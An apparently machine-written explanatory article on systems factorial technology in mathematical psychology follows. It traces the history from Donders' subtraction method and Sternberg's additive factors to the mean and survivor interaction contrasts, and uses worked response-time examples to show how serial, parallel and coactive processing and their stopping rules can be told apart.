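# Systems factorial technology and the survivor interaction contrast: inferring how hidden processes combine from response times

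## Background: reading hidden processes from response times

Systems factorial technology is a method in mathematical psychology for working out how two or more hidden processes combine to produce a response. It uses response time, measured from the start of a trial (usually when a stimulus appears) to the response. The psychologists Townsend and Nozawa set out the method in 1995, and researchers have since applied it to tasks such as visual search and recognizing faces and words.

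A person sits in front of two small lights, one on the left and one on the right, and has to press a button as soon as either comes on. On some trials both come on together, and a clock records a response time of, say, 400 milliseconds. Several things happened in that time, but the clock records only the total. The person may have checked the left light and then the right, or watched both at once. Or perhaps the two faint signals added up to a stronger one.

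Knowing how long a person takes with each light alone is not enough to tell how they process both together. As Houpt, Blaha and colleagues (2013) point out in *Systems factorial technology with R*, people who are slower when both lights are present might be handling them one at a time, each at full speed, or both at once, with each light slowing the work on the other.

### Donders and the subtraction method

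Before 1850, most physiologists thought nerves conducted too fast for anyone to measure. Hermann von Helmholtz then measured the speed in frogs by stimulating a nerve at two points, timing the muscle's contraction from each, and taking the difference. The Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders applied the same method to thought. In *Die Schnelligkeit psychischer Processe* ("The speed of mental processes", 1868), he listed twelve steps between a stimulus and a signal given by hand or voice, and conceded that he could not time most of them individually. But he could insert an extra mental operation into the chain and measure how much longer the whole chain took.

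One of Donders's experiments used coloured light. In the simple version, people reacted to a light as fast as they could. In the other version, they signalled with the right hand if the light was red and the left if it was white, which took 0.154 seconds longer on average across five people. Donders interpreted that difference as the time needed to tell the colours apart and choose the matching hand.

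To split it further he devised three tasks, here with spoken vowels:

- Task A: the listener knows which vowel is coming and repeats it.
- Task B: the listener does not know which vowel is coming and repeats whichever it is.
- Task C: any of the vowels may come, but the listener answers only one of them and stays silent for the rest.

Donders's own mean times were 201 ms for A, 284 ms for B and 237 ms for C. On his reasoning C adds recognition to A, and B adds the choice of a response to C. Recognition therefore took 36 ms and choice 47 ms. (He also worked out the same differences from his fastest times, averaged the two sets, and ended with 39 and 36 ms.)

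The arithmetic needs two assumptions, which Meyer, Osman and colleagues (1988) describe in *Modern Mental Chronometry*. The first is that the mental operations happen strictly one after another, so that their durations add up to the total. The second, called pure insertion, is that the experimenter can add or remove an operation without changing any of the others.

Pure insertion is doubtful, and some of the best evidence against it is in Donders's own paper. When he ran the tasks with written vowels, comparing tasks A and B suggested that recognising and answering a letter took about twice as long as doing so for a sound. In task C, the difference between letters and sounds nearly vanished. Donders plausibly explained that people in task C could hold the one wanted letter in mind beforehand, whereas in task B they had to avoid expecting any particular letter. If so, recognition in task C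 was a different and easier operation than in task B, so subtracting one time from the other does not isolate the time taken by the choice.

Donders had noticed the same weakness in Helmholtz's work. Helmholtz had also estimated nerve speed in people, by stimulating the skin at points nearer to the brain and farther from it. His method assumed that the brain's share of the time stayed the same. Donders thought this as unlikely as a person entering a room by two different doors, with different business each time, and leaving by a third after exactly the same interval.

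In 1893 the psychologist Oswald Külpe published a critique that did lasting damage to the subtraction method. Laboratories were getting very different durations for what should have been the same operation, depending on how practised their subjects were and what they were set to expect. Meyer and colleagues call the next half-century the "Dark Age" of this kind of research. According to Radboud University's *Biography F.C. Donders*, the idea of subtraction still underlies the most widely used methods of functional brain imaging, as does Donders's observation that the working brain consumes oxygen from the blood.

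In 1969, Saul Sternberg avoided the problem by keeping the task the same and making parts of it easier or harder. Systems factorial technology builds on this method. It also drops Donders's other assumption, that the operations follow one another, because it is designed to test whether they do.

### Architectures and stopping rules

One process, called a channel, handles the left light, and a second channel handles the right light. The architecture is the arrangement of the channels, and there are three kinds.

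In a serial architecture, the channels work one after the other, though the order can vary. A person may check the left light first on one trial and the right light first on the next. In a parallel architecture, the channels start together and each finishes separately. In a coactive architecture, the channels add their evidence to a single total, and the person responds when that total reaches a threshold. Houpt and colleagues class coactive processing as a special case of parallel processing because both channels work at once. Other parallel systems make a separate decision about each light and then combine the decisions, whereas a coactive system makes one decision from the pooled evidence.

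The stopping rule determines how much processing must finish before the person presses the button. Under an OR rule, the person responds as soon as any one channel finishes, and under an AND rule, only when all of them have. Knowing the architecture does not reveal the stopping rule, or vice versa. Someone who checks the lights in turn can stop after finding the first one lit or go on to the other, and someone who watches both at once can respond to the first detection or wait for the second.

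The instructions also do not always reveal which rule a person is using. If the task is "press only when both lights are on", a person has to use an AND rule to get it right. If either light will do, an OR rule is enough, but people may still process both. Houpt and colleagues note that researchers have observed this in some clinical populations.

Two architectures with two stopping rules each make four combinations. The coactive architecture adds a fifth possibility, which has no separate stopping rule because its channels never finish separately. *Systems Factorial Technology Explained to Humans* (Harding, Goulet and colleagues, 2016) presents these five as the standard set that the method can tell apart.

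Suppose that on one trial, with both lights on, the left channel needs 200 ms to finish and the right channel 260 ms, and ignore the time it takes to move a finger.

| Combination | How the response comes about | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| Serial OR | The person checks one light, finds it on and responds | 200 or 260 ms, depending on which light comes first |
| Serial AND | The person checks one light, then the other, then responds | 460 ms |
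| Parallel OR | Both channels run at once and the faster one triggers the response | 200 ms |
| Parallel AND | Both channels run at once and the response waits for the slower one | 260 ms |
| Coactive | Evidence from both lights fills one total | about 113 ms |

To calculate the coactive figure, we must also assume that each channel delivers evidence at a steady rate and that the common total needs as much evidence as either channel would need alone. The left channel then supplies 1/200 of the threshold every millisecond and the right channel 1/260, so together they reach it in about 113 ms. Harding and colleagues compare this to two workers screwing ten nuts onto a single wheel. If one is slow, the other can put in more than half of them.

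The table also shows why we can learn so little from a single reading. A reading of 260 ms fits serial OR and parallel AND equally well, and because nobody can observe the channel durations of 200 and 260 ms, we could assume other durations that make it fit any of the five models.

The arrangements in the list are also possible when the channels are not visual or do not belong to a person. An artificial agent trained by reward may acquire more than one drive, meaning a learned influence that favours particular outcomes or actions. It might have one drive towards finishing a task quickly and another towards avoiding damage. When both favour the same action, they might race, so that whichever completes first produces the action. The agent might instead sum them, alternate between them, or act only when both have completed. Its behaviour could look much the same in each case, so a method for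 telling these arrangements apart from the outside is of interest here. Nobody appears to have published a test of this kind on an agent's drives.

### Distribution and survivor functions

Channel durations vary from trial to trial, so the same person facing the same two lights produces a spread of response times. Here are ten, in milliseconds, sorted from fastest to slowest:

310, 340, 360, 380, 400, 420, 450, 500, 580, 760

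The usual summary is the mean, which is 450 ms, but it is not very typical of this set. Seven of the ten responses took 450 ms or less, and the slow ones pull the mean up. Response times commonly have this lopsided shape because the body limits how fast a response can be, but a lapse of attention can delay one a great deal.

The distribution function, F(t), keeps the whole spread. It gives the probability that the response has come by time t. The survivor function, S(t), is its complement, the probability that no response has yet come by time t:

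S(t) = P(T > t) = 1 − F(t)

where T is the response time on a randomly chosen trial. To estimate S(400) from the ten times, count how many are longer than 400 ms. There are five (420, 450, 500, 580 and 760), so S(400) = 0.5. The response at exactly 400 ms counts as already made. In the same way S(300) = 1, because nobody has responded by then, S(500) = 0.2, and S(760) = 0. Plotted against time, the survivor function starts at 1 and steps down to 0 as the responses come in.

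Because response times cannot be negative, the area under the survivor function equals the mean, which is 450 ms for these ten responses. But very different curves can have the same area under them. If all ten responses took exactly 450 ms, the mean would be the same, but S(400) would be 1 instead of 0.5, and S(500) would be 0 instead of 0.2. Two ways of combining channels might therefore produce the same mean but different survivor functions.

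### Factors, levels and interactions

Even a detailed description of the response times describes only the total time, so the experimenter has to interfere with the channels to learn about them. Harding and colleagues imagine a car plant, closed to outsiders, where two workers fit the front wheels. An observer who can see only when a chassis goes in and when a car comes out could still learn something by keeping one worker awake all night, then the other, then both, and watching how production changed.

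The experimenter does this by dimming the lights. A factor is a feature of the situation that the experimenter sets, and the two factors here are the brightness of the left light and the brightness of the right light. Each factor has two levels. H (high salience) means a bright light and a fast channel, and L (low salience) means a dim light and a slow channel. Crossing the factors gives a 2 by 2 design with four conditions, HH, HL, LH and LL, where the first letter is the level of the left light and the second is the level of the right. Both lights come on in all four conditions.

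Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. Otherwise, their effects are additive. To see how this bears on architecture, suppose the left channel again takes 200 ms and the right channel 260 ms, and that dimming a light adds exactly 100 ms to its own channel.

| Condition | Serial AND | Parallel AND |
|---|---|---|
| HH | 460 ms | 260 ms |
| LH | 560 ms | 300 ms |
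| HL | 560 ms | 360 ms |
| LL | 660 ms | 360 ms |

In the serial case, dimming the left light adds 100 ms to the response time whether the right light is bright or dim, so the effects are additive. In the parallel case, the same change adds 40 ms when the right light is bright and nothing when it is dim, because the response then has to wait for the right channel anyway. Dimming has the same effect on each channel in both systems, so the factors interact in the parallel case only because the channels combine differently.

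The inference depends on selective influence, the assumption that each factor changes the duration of its own channel and no other.

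## 1969 to 1990: additive factors, and why serial and parallel systems looked alike

### Additive factors

*The discovery of processing stages* (Saul Sternberg, 1969) set out the additive-factor method, in which experimenters make parts of a task easier or harder. If a response depends on two successive stages with durations A and B, the total time is A + B. If one factor lengthens only the first stage and another lengthens only the second, their effects on the mean response time add. This holds however much the durations vary from trial to trial, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means.

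Sternberg inferred stages from how factors affect mean response time. If the effects of two factors add up, the factors probably act on different stages, and if they interact, the factors probably have a stage in common. *A Critical Path Generalization of the Additive Factor Method* (Schweickert, 1978) gives as examples making a stimulus fuzzy to prolong perception and offering more choices to prolong the decision. But the method doesn't reveal how long a stage lasts or where it comes in the order.

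Additive effects are also easy to find by accident. A factor with no effect is additive with every other factor, so both factors have to show a clear effect of their own. A small experiment can miss a real interaction, and Townsend noted in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing* (1990) that some of the many studies reporting additivity may have lacked the statistical power to detect one.

Even a well-established additive result does not prove two stages. In a Stroop task, people name the colour of a word, and are slower when the word names a different colour. Tom Stafford and colleagues varied both the saturation of the colour and whether the word matched it, and the two effects on mean response time were additive. Stafford and Gurney (2011), in *Additive Factors Do Not Imply Discrete Processing Stages*, argued that a single process influenced by both factors could produce this pattern.

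Sternberg (2013), in *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects*, replied that their simulation was not additive. At five levels of saturation, a conflicting word took longer than a neutral one by 1.77, 1.10, 1.00, 1.12 and 1.47 in the model's arbitrary units, and additivity requires these differences to be equal. Sternberg accepted that some other rivals to the stage model can produce additive effects on the mean. One is the cascade model, in which each process passes on partial results before it finishes. But every such rival so far has kept separate processes, with each factor influencing only one of them. Additive means are therefore better evidence that two processes are separate than that they run one after the other.

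### The straight line in memory search

Sternberg had already argued for one-at-a-time processing in 1966, based on an experiment on short-term memory. People memorized a short list of items, saw a test item, and said whether it had been on the list. Mean response time rose with list length in a nearly straight line. Sternberg concluded that people compared the test item with the remembered items one by one, taking the same average time for each.

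Egeth recognized in the same year that a parallel search usually would not give a flat line, although many psychologists assumed it would. If the comparisons vary in duration and the response has to wait for all of them, response time rises with list length because a longer list is more likely to include a slow comparison. Each extra item adds less time than the one before, so the line bends. Sternberg rejected parallel search because the observed line was steeper than any curve that this kind of parallel search could produce.

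That rejected only parallel systems with unlimited capacity, in which each comparison runs as fast in company as it does alone. Suppose that the system has a fixed amount of capacity and divides it equally among the comparisons still unfinished. With four under way, each runs at a quarter of full speed, and the others speed up whenever one finishes. The table shows the mean time to finish every comparison if a single comparison on its own takes 40 ms on average. (It assumes exponential durations, which the next example explains.)

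| Items on the list | Serial | Parallel, unlimited capacity | Parallel, shared capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 ms | 40 ms | 40 ms |
| 2 | 80 ms | 60 ms | 80 ms |
| 3 | 120 ms | 73 ms | 120 ms |
| 4 | 160 ms | 83 ms | 160 ms |

By the early 1970s several researchers, including Townsend, had published parallel models that produced the straight line. A flat line can still be strong evidence for parallel processing, but a rising one shows only that capacity is limited somewhere. Serial search is one possible cause of that limit.

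Townsend complained in 1990 that psychologists had gone back to treating a rising straight line as proof of serial search. Some defended the habit by saying the serial explanation was simpler, but Townsend doubted this because practice can make search times depend much less on the number of items. A parallel search could change in this way if practice loosened a limit on its capacity, whereas a serial search would have to be replaced by a different kind of mechanism. Townsend also worried that researchers who called a process serial for convenience would soon take it as a fact.

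### Two different systems with identical data

The resemblance between serial and parallel systems can go well beyond a straight line. For the person watching two lights, the two channels might run independently in parallel, with exponential durations averaging 300 ms for the left and 600 ms for the right. Exponential durations are memoryless, meaning that a process's chance of finishing in the next instant is the same however long it has been running.

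The left channel finishes at a rate of 1/300 per millisecond and the right at a rate of 1/600. Their combined rate is 1/200, so the first completion takes 200 ms on average. The left channel accounts for two-thirds of that rate, so it finishes first with probability 2/3. When it does, the right channel is no closer to finishing than it was at the start and needs another 600 ms on average. When the right channel finishes first, the left needs another 300 ms on average. The second wait therefore averages 2/3 × 600 + 1/3 × 300 = 500 ms, and both channels have finished after a mean of 700 ms.

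A serial system could start with the left light with probability 2/3 and with the right light otherwise. Whichever it starts with, the first stage has an exponential duration with a mean of 200 ms. The second stage is also exponential, with a mean of 600 ms if the right light remains and 300 ms if the left light remains. This system also takes 200 ms on average to finish one light and 700 ms to finish both.

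The two systems have the same distributions as well as the same means. Consider the trials on which the left channel finishes at time s and the right at some later time t. The probability density of that outcome is

Parallel: (1/300)e^(−s/300) × (1/600)e^(−t/600)

Serial: (2/3) × (1/200)e^(−s/200) × (1/600)e^(−(t−s)/600)

In the serial line, 2/3 × 1/200 equals 1/300, and the exponents add up to −s/300 − t/600, exactly as in the parallel line. The same is true when the right channel finishes first. So an experimenter who saw both completion times and their order, which is more than a button press reveals, could not tell which system produced them, however many trials they ran.

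Townsend summarized results for exponential systems in *A note on the identifiability of parallel and serial processes* (1971), and by 1977 Townsend and Vorberg had each proved equivalences between wide classes of serial and parallel models. One pair of equivalent models comes from research on free recall. When people name as many American cities as they can, the gaps between their answers grow. In 1963 McGill explained this with a serial model in which a person draws items from memory at random, one at a time, and rejects any already reported. Zhang, Liu and Townsend point out in *A Theoretical Study of Process Dependence for Standard Two-Process Serial Models* (2017) that this model is identical to a parallel one in which the person starts retrieving all the items at once, and each takes its own exponentially distributed time.

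No parallel system exactly matches a serial system that always handles the left light first, although one can come as close as we like. Townsend stresses that only the mathematical descriptions of the two kinds of system coincide, and only for a particular kind of experiment, so the equivalence does not mean that they work in the same way.

### Changing the speed of one process

A different experiment can therefore separate serial and parallel systems. Townsend described six methods in 1990, some of which use accuracy instead of response time. In one, people see five items either together for 200 ms or one at a time for 200 ms each. When the items appear together, a serial system has only about 40 ms for each, so its accuracy should drop sharply, while a parallel system still has the full 200 ms for each. Eriksen and Spencer (1969) and Shiffrin and Gardner (1972) used this design and found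 support for parallel processing.

Systems factorial technology developed from another of the six methods, which uses a separate factor to change the speed of each process. Suppose that dimming the left light raises the left channel's mean duration from 300 to 600 ms. In the parallel system, nothing else has to change. Both channels now average 600 ms, so the first completion takes 300 ms on average and each channel is equally likely to finish first.

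The serial system can match this only if it starts with the left light half the time instead of two-thirds, and if its first stage takes 300 ms instead of 200 even when it starts with the right light. Dimming the left light would then slow the processing of the right light, which violates selective influence. If the experimenter can rely on selective influence, they can rule out this serial system.

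Schweickert developed the idea in 1978 by borrowing critical path analysis, a technique for scheduling large projects. In this analysis, a task is represented as a network of processes, some of which cannot start until others have finished, and the response comes at the end of the longest path through the network. A process not on the longest path has slack, meaning it can run late by a certain amount without delaying the response.

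Schweickert proved that if two processes are not on a path together, prolonging both delays the response by the larger of their separate effects. In the background section's parallel AND example, dimming the left light added 40 ms, dimming the right added 100 ms, and dimming both added only 100 ms.

Processes that follow one another can also interact if other processes run alongside them. In one of Schweickert's examples, process Y needs the result of process X, which finishes at time 2, but Y also has to wait for something else and starts at time 5. Y finishes at 9, while a longer path elsewhere in the network holds up the response until 11. Prolonging X by 7 units delays the response by 2, and prolonging Y by 6 delays it by 4. Prolonging both delays it by 8, which is 2 more than the sum, because each delay uses up slack that would otherwise have absorbed some of the other. Under Sternberg's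 method, this interaction would have suggested that the factors prolonging X and Y affected a shared stage, an inference Schweickert warned against.

Schweickert applied the method to an experiment by Greenwald in which people responded to two stimuli at once, and located two bottlenecks. People seemed to make only one decision at a time, except perhaps when the responses naturally matched the stimuli. Some process also took longer when the stimuli conflicted.

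The theorems require factors with large effects, because very short prolongations can make some sequential arrangements look concurrent. They also treat durations as fixed, although real durations vary. Schweickert thought this raised formidable statistical problems, since the average of the longer of two varying durations is generally greater than the longer of their two averages.

### The mean interaction contrast

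Other work in this period did allow for random durations. It expresses the interaction as a single number, the mean interaction contrast (MIC), which we can calculate from the mean response times in the four conditions of the 2 by 2 design:

MIC = mean RT(LL) − mean RT(LH) − mean RT(HL) + mean RT(HH)

If the effects of the two factors add, the MIC is zero. It is positive if slowing both channels increases the mean response time by more than the sum of the increases from slowing each one separately, and negative if it increases it by less. Time spent on something else, such as moving a finger, cancels out as long as its mean is the same in all four conditions.

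The table uses the fixed durations from the background section, which are 200 ms for the left channel and 260 ms for the right, with 100 ms added when a light is dimmed. The serial OR system starts with each light equally often. In the coactive system, dimming a light lowers the rate at which its channel supplies evidence.

| Combination | HH | LH | HL | LL | MIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial OR | 230 ms | 280 ms | 280 ms | 330 ms | 0 |
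| Serial AND | 460 ms | 560 ms | 560 ms | 660 ms | 0 |
| Parallel OR | 200 ms | 260 ms | 200 ms | 300 ms | +40 ms |
| Parallel AND | 260 ms | 300 ms | 360 ms | 360 ms | −40 ms |
| Coactive | 113 ms | 139 ms | 129 ms | 164 ms | +9 ms |

For serial AND, write A and B for the mean durations of the two channels, with a subscript for the level of each factor. The contrast is then

(A_L + B_L) − (A_L + B_H) − (A_H + B_L) + (A_H + B_H) = 0

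because every term appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Serial OR works in the same way, except that each channel's duration counts only on the trials when that channel goes first. The terms still cancel if the chance of starting with the left light is the same in all four conditions. A person who always starts with the brighter light breaks that condition. With the durations in the table, and an even chance of starting with either light when they are equally bright, this person's MIC would be 330 − 260 − 200 + 230 = +100 ms, even though the processing is serial.

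In a parallel AND system, the two delays partly overlap, so the MIC is negative. In a parallel OR system, a fast right channel can trigger the response before a delay on the left matters. Slowing the right channel makes this less likely, so a delay on the left adds more to the response time and the MIC is positive. The two MICs in the table are equal in size because the shorter of two durations plus the longer always equals the total of the two. The contrasts for parallel OR and parallel AND must therefore add up to the contrast for serial AND, which is zero.

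The signs stay the same when the durations are random. In the exponential example, suppose dimming doubles each channel's mean, from 300 to 600 ms on the left and from 600 to 1,200 ms on the right. The mean time to the first completion is 200 ms in HH, 300 in LH, 240 in HL and 400 in LL, which gives an MIC of +60 ms. The mean times to finish both are 700, 900, 1,260 and 1,400 ms, in the same order, which gives an MIC of −60 ms.

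Researchers developed general proofs over about fifteen years. Townsend showed in 1974 that independent parallel channels under an AND rule give a negative interaction. *Uncovering mental processes with factorial experiments* (1984), also by Townsend, analysed mean response time in models that add the durations of two processes and in models that take the longer of the two. Townsend and Schweickert then extended the results to processes whose durations depend on one another. Townsend and Nozawa proved in 1988 that independent parallel channels under an OR rule give a positive interaction.

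A researcher who measures an MIC can rule out several combinations, but sometimes more than one remains. Parallel OR and coactive systems both give a positive value. Researchers can't use the size of that value to distinguish the two in practice, because it depends on channel durations that nobody can observe. The two values differ in the table, but a weaker dimming of the lights could bring the parallel OR value down to 9 ms as well. A value of zero doesn't show whether a serial system stopped after one light or went on to the other. To separate these cases, Townsend and Nozawa in 1995 applied the same contrast to the survivor functions instead of the means.

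## 1995: the double factorial experiment and the survivor interaction contrast

In 1995 Townsend and Nozawa published *Spatio-temporal properties of elementary perception*, which combined an experimental design, a set of theorems and two experiments on detecting light. They had been working towards it since at least 1988, when, according to Townsend's list of publications, they gave a talk called "Strong evidence for parallel processing with simple dot stimuli". By 1992 they were speaking about the "double factorial paradigm", as the design is still called.

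### Nine kinds of trial

The design is doubly factorial because, at each of two positions, the experimenter varies whether a target appears and whether it is bright or dim. Each position can therefore be empty, dim or bright, which makes nine kinds of trial. Altieri (2026) therefore calls it a 3 × 3 design in *The Abelian group structure of full factorial designs*.

| | Right light absent | Right light dim | Right light bright |
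|---|---|---|---|
| Left light absent | No target | Right only, dim | Right only, bright |
| Left light dim | Left only, dim | LL | LH |
| Left light bright | Left only, bright | HL | HH |

The survivor interaction contrast (SIC) uses only the trials with both lights on, which are the HH, HL, LH and LL conditions of the 2 by 2 design.

The other five kinds of trial are also needed. Without the empty trials, a person could press the button as soon as each trial began and never be wrong. The trials with one light test whether dimming it slows a person down when it is the only light. They also provide the baseline for the capacity coefficient, which compares a person's speed with two lights to the speed predicted from each light alone.

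The same nine kinds of trial work for either stopping rule. A person told to press for any light should press on eight of the nine, and a person told to press only when both lights are on should press on four. Either way, the experimenter gets response times from all four conditions with both lights on.

Many experimenters use equal numbers of trials with no light, only the left light, only the right light, and both lights. The right light then comes on half the time whether or not the left one does, so participants can't use one light to predict the other. But a block of 80 trials has only 20 with both lights on, and just five in each of the conditions that the SIC uses.

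### The contrast at every moment

The SIC takes the same sums and differences as the mean interaction contrast (MIC), but of the four survivor functions at every time t:

SIC(t) = S_LL(t) − S_LH(t) − S_HL(t) + S_HH(t)

Suppose that 400 ms after the lights come on, the person has not yet responded on 80% of LL trials, 60% of LH trials, 55% of HL trials and 30% of HH trials. Then SIC(400) = 0.80 − 0.60 − 0.55 + 0.30 = −0.05. Repeating the calculation at other times gives a curve. The curve starts at zero because the person has not yet responded on any trial, so the sum is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. It returns to zero once the person has responded on every trial.

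Regrouping the terms makes the curve easier to interpret:

SIC(t) = [S_LL(t) − S_HL(t)] − [S_LH(t) − S_HH(t)]

The first bracket measures how much dimming the left light increases the share of responses not yet made at time t, with the right light dim. The second measures the same effect with the right light bright. A positive SIC therefore means that dimming the left light has a larger effect at time t when the right light is dim than when it is bright.

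In this example, the left channel (A) takes exactly 200 ms when its light is bright and 400 ms when it is dim. The right channel (B) takes 300 ms when its light is bright and 500 ms when it is dim.

Suppose the coactive system has a threshold of 1,200 units of evidence for the common total. Channel A supplies 4 units per millisecond when its light is bright and 2 when it is dim, and channel B supplies 3 or 1. With both lights bright, the total grows by 7 units per millisecond and reaches the threshold after about 171 ms.

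| Combination | HH | LH | HL | LL | SIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel OR | 200 ms | 300 ms | 200 ms | 400 ms | +1 from 300 to 400 ms |
| Parallel AND | 300 ms | 400 ms | 500 ms | 500 ms | −1 from 300 to 400 ms |
| Serial OR, A first | 200 ms | 400 ms | 200 ms | 400 ms | 0 throughout |
| Serial AND | 500 ms | 700 ms | 700 ms | 900 ms | −1 from 500 to 700 ms, then +1 from 700 to 900 ms |
| Coactive | 171 ms | 240 ms | 240 ms | 400 ms | −1 from 171 to 240 ms, then +1 from 240 to 400 ms |

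With fixed durations, each survivor function stays at 1 until the response and then drops to 0. In the parallel AND row, all four are at 1 until the HH response at 300 ms, when the SIC becomes 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. At 400 ms the LH response comes and the SIC returns to 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0. The HL and LL responses both come at 500 ms, so the drops in their survivor functions cancel and the SIC stays at 0.

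All five curves differ, so the SIC can distinguish the two pairs of systems that the MIC could not. The serial OR curve is flat, while the serial AND curve dips and then rises. The coactive curve goes below zero before rising above it, while the parallel OR curve never goes below zero.

The SIC also contains everything that the MIC does. Because the area under each survivor function is a mean response time, the area under the SIC is the MIC:

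∫ SIC(t) dt = MIC, with the integral running from zero to infinity

Area below the zero line counts as negative. In the parallel OR row, the area is 1 × 100 ms, which matches 400 − 300 − 200 + 200 = +100 ms. In the serial AND row, the negative and positive stretches are each 200 ms long and cancel. In the coactive row, areas of about −69 ms and +160 ms add up to an MIC of about +91 ms.

### Where the shapes come from

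Real channel durations vary from trial to trial, so real SICs are smooth curves without steps of ±1. Townsend and Nozawa showed that the signatures still appear in these curves. Their assumptions, which Gondan describes as fairly weak in *Interaction contrasts for choice responses*, are selective influence and stochastic dominance. Stochastic dominance means that at every time t, a channel is at least as likely to be unfinished when its light is dim as when it is bright. The theorems don't require a particular family of distributions, but they do assume that people make almost no errors.

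The derivations are simplest when the two channels are independent. S_AL(t) is the survivor function of channel A when its light is dim, and S_AH(t) is the function when the light is bright. S_BL(t) and S_BH(t) are the corresponding functions for channel B.

In a parallel OR system, the person has not yet responded at time t only if neither channel has finished. The probability of that is the product of the two channels' survivor functions, so in the LL condition it is S_AL(t) × S_BL(t). Putting the four products into the SIC and factorizing gives

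SIC(t) = [S_AL(t) − S_AH(t)] × [S_BL(t) − S_BH(t)]

Stochastic dominance means that neither bracket can be negative, so the SIC can't be negative either.

The curve can be very shallow, however. In the earlier exponential example, where dimming doubled each channel's mean duration and the MIC was +60 ms, the SIC peaks at about 0.056, a little before 560 ms. An experimenter would therefore have to detect a difference of less than six percentage points, even at the peak, in a design with few trials per condition.

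In a parallel AND system, the person has responded by time t only if both channels have finished, so it is the distribution functions that multiply. Each survivor function is 1 minus such a product. The four 1s cancel, which leaves

SIC(t) = −[F_AH(t) − F_AL(t)] × [F_BH(t) − F_BL(t)]

Both brackets are again zero or positive, because a channel with a bright light is at least as likely to have finished as one with a dim light. The minus sign therefore keeps the whole curve at or below zero.

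In a serial OR system, the person checks A first with probability p and otherwise checks B first, and the first check settles the response. The survivor function in the LL condition is p × S_AL(t) + (1 − p) × S_BL(t). When the four conditions are combined into the SIC, each of the four channel functions is added once and subtracted once, so the SIC is zero at every t. As with the MIC, this holds only if p is the same in all four conditions.

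A flat curve, like additive means, can also appear because one factor has no effect on the response time. This happens in a parallel OR system if channel A always finishes first, even though dimming the right light slows channel B. For example, if A takes 200 or 250 ms and B takes 300 or 500 ms, the brightness of the right light never affects the response time. An experimenter should therefore check that both lights affect response times when they appear together. The LL survivor function should be the highest of the four and the HH function the lowest, with real gaps between them.

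For a serial AND system, let D(u) be the effect of dimming the right light on channel B alone, so D(u) = S_BL(u) − S_BH(u). If channel A goes first and takes a milliseconds, then at time t channel B has had t − a milliseconds, and the effect of dimming the right light is D(t − a). Averaging over A's durations in each condition gives

SIC(t) = average of D(t − A_L) − average of D(t − A_H)

where A_L and A_H are channel A's durations with a dim and a bright light. (If B goes first, the two channels simply change places.)

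In the worked example, D is 1 from 300 to 500 ms and 0 elsewhere. Dimming the right light therefore delays the response from 500 to 700 ms if A took 200 ms, and from 700 to 900 ms if A took 400 ms. Subtracting the earlier effect from the later one produces a dip followed by a rise. Both effects have the same area, which is the average delay in channel B, so the total area of the difference is zero.

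The curve can cross zero more than once. Suppose channel A takes 100 or 500 ms equally often with a bright light, and 200 or 600 ms equally often with a dim one, while channel B always takes 300 ms with a bright light and 310 ms with a dim one. The SIC is then −0.5 just after 400 ms, +0.5 just after 500, −0.5 just after 800 and +0.5 just after 900. The curve crosses zero only once if the channels' distributions are strictly log-concave, a mild condition that rules out double peaks like these.

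### Why the coactive curve dips

In the coactive example, dimming either light lowers the total rate by 2 units per millisecond. Lowering it from 7 to 5 delays the response by about 69 ms, but lowering it from 5 to 3 delays it by 160 ms. The same reduction causes a longer delay when the rate is already lower. The first delay produces the negative part of the SIC and the second produces the positive part, so the positive part is larger.

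The rates can also vary between trials. As long as they stay constant within each trial and dimming a light never raises its channel's rate, each trial contributes a curve of this form, with the smaller negative part first. The average of these curves also starts negative and has a positive total area.

Evidence may instead arrive as a Poisson process, in which counts occur at random moments but at a constant average rate, like clicks from a Geiger counter. Suppose the person responds at the twelfth count. When both lights are bright, channel A supplies an average of 4 counts per 100 ms and channel B supplies 3. Dimming a light again lowers its channel's average by 2.

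Let m be the expected number of counts by time t. The survivor function is the probability that fewer than twelve counts have occurred by then, and it falls from 1 to 0 as m increases. The curve steepens until m = 11 and then flattens. Where it is steepening, a given drop in m has a larger effect when m starts higher, so dimming the left light matters more when the right light is bright, and the SIC is negative. Where it is flattening, dimming the left light matters more when the right light is dim, and the SIC is positive.

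With these rates, m is below 11 in every condition until 157 ms, so the SIC is negative until then. From about 367 ms, m is above 11 in every condition and the SIC is positive. The SIC crosses zero at about 225 ms. The mean response times in the four conditions are the same as with steady evidence, so the area under the SIC is again about +91 ms.

The dip appears only if the coactive system needs more than one count to respond. If a single count is enough, the survivor function is e^(−(a+b)t), where a and b are the two channels' rates. This is the product of two exponential survivor functions, so the coactive system is identical to a parallel OR system with independent exponential channels, and no number of trials would distinguish them.

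Houpt and Townsend (2011), in *An Extension of SIC Predictions to the Wiener Coactive Model*, describe the coactive SIC for Poisson processes as going down, up and down again, with an early negative region smaller than the later positive one. They extended the analysis to Wiener processes, in which evidence drifts upwards but fluctuates continuously and can temporarily fall. In 2025, according to the list of publications, they generalized the coactive SIC to Poisson processes whose rates change over time and to the linear ballistic accumulator, in which evidence rises in a straight line at a rate that varies between trials. These extensions matter because the coactive SIC has no single formula like those for the parallel systems. Its shape depends on how the evidence builds up, so researchers have to establish it separately for each family of models.

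### Channels that vary together

Independence is a strong assumption for two channels in the same person, because both are likely to be slow on a trial when the person is drowsy. The parallel formulas multiply the channels' probabilities, which is wrong when the channels are correlated, so the signatures might disappear too.

Zhang and Dzhafarov (2015), in *Noncontextuality with Marginal Selectivity in Reconstructing Mental Architectures*, give a short proof that the results also hold for dependent channels. Dzhafarov, Schweickert and Sung had already shown this in 2004. They held fixed only the randomness that the channels share, which leaves two independent channels, and then applied the older theorems. For anything more complex than a simple race, they needed extra assumptions, such as that the durations have density functions. Zhang and Dzhafarov hold all the randomness fixed, which makes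 those assumptions unnecessary. They present the proof technique as their main contribution, since the results themselves were mostly known.

A single random quantity R stands for everything that varies from trial to trial, such as alertness and noise in the nerves. When R has the value r, channel A's duration depends only on r and the brightness of the left light, and channel B's only on r and the brightness of the right light. This is how Zhang and Dzhafarov define selective influence. They also assume that, for every r, a channel takes at least as long with a dim light as with a bright one.

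For any one value of r, the four response times are fixed numbers, as in the worked example. HH is never slower than LH or HL, and LL is never faster than either. The SIC for that r is therefore −1 between the HH response and the earlier of the LH and HL responses, +1 between the later of those two and the LL response, and zero the rest of the time. The −1 and +1 intervals can each have zero length.

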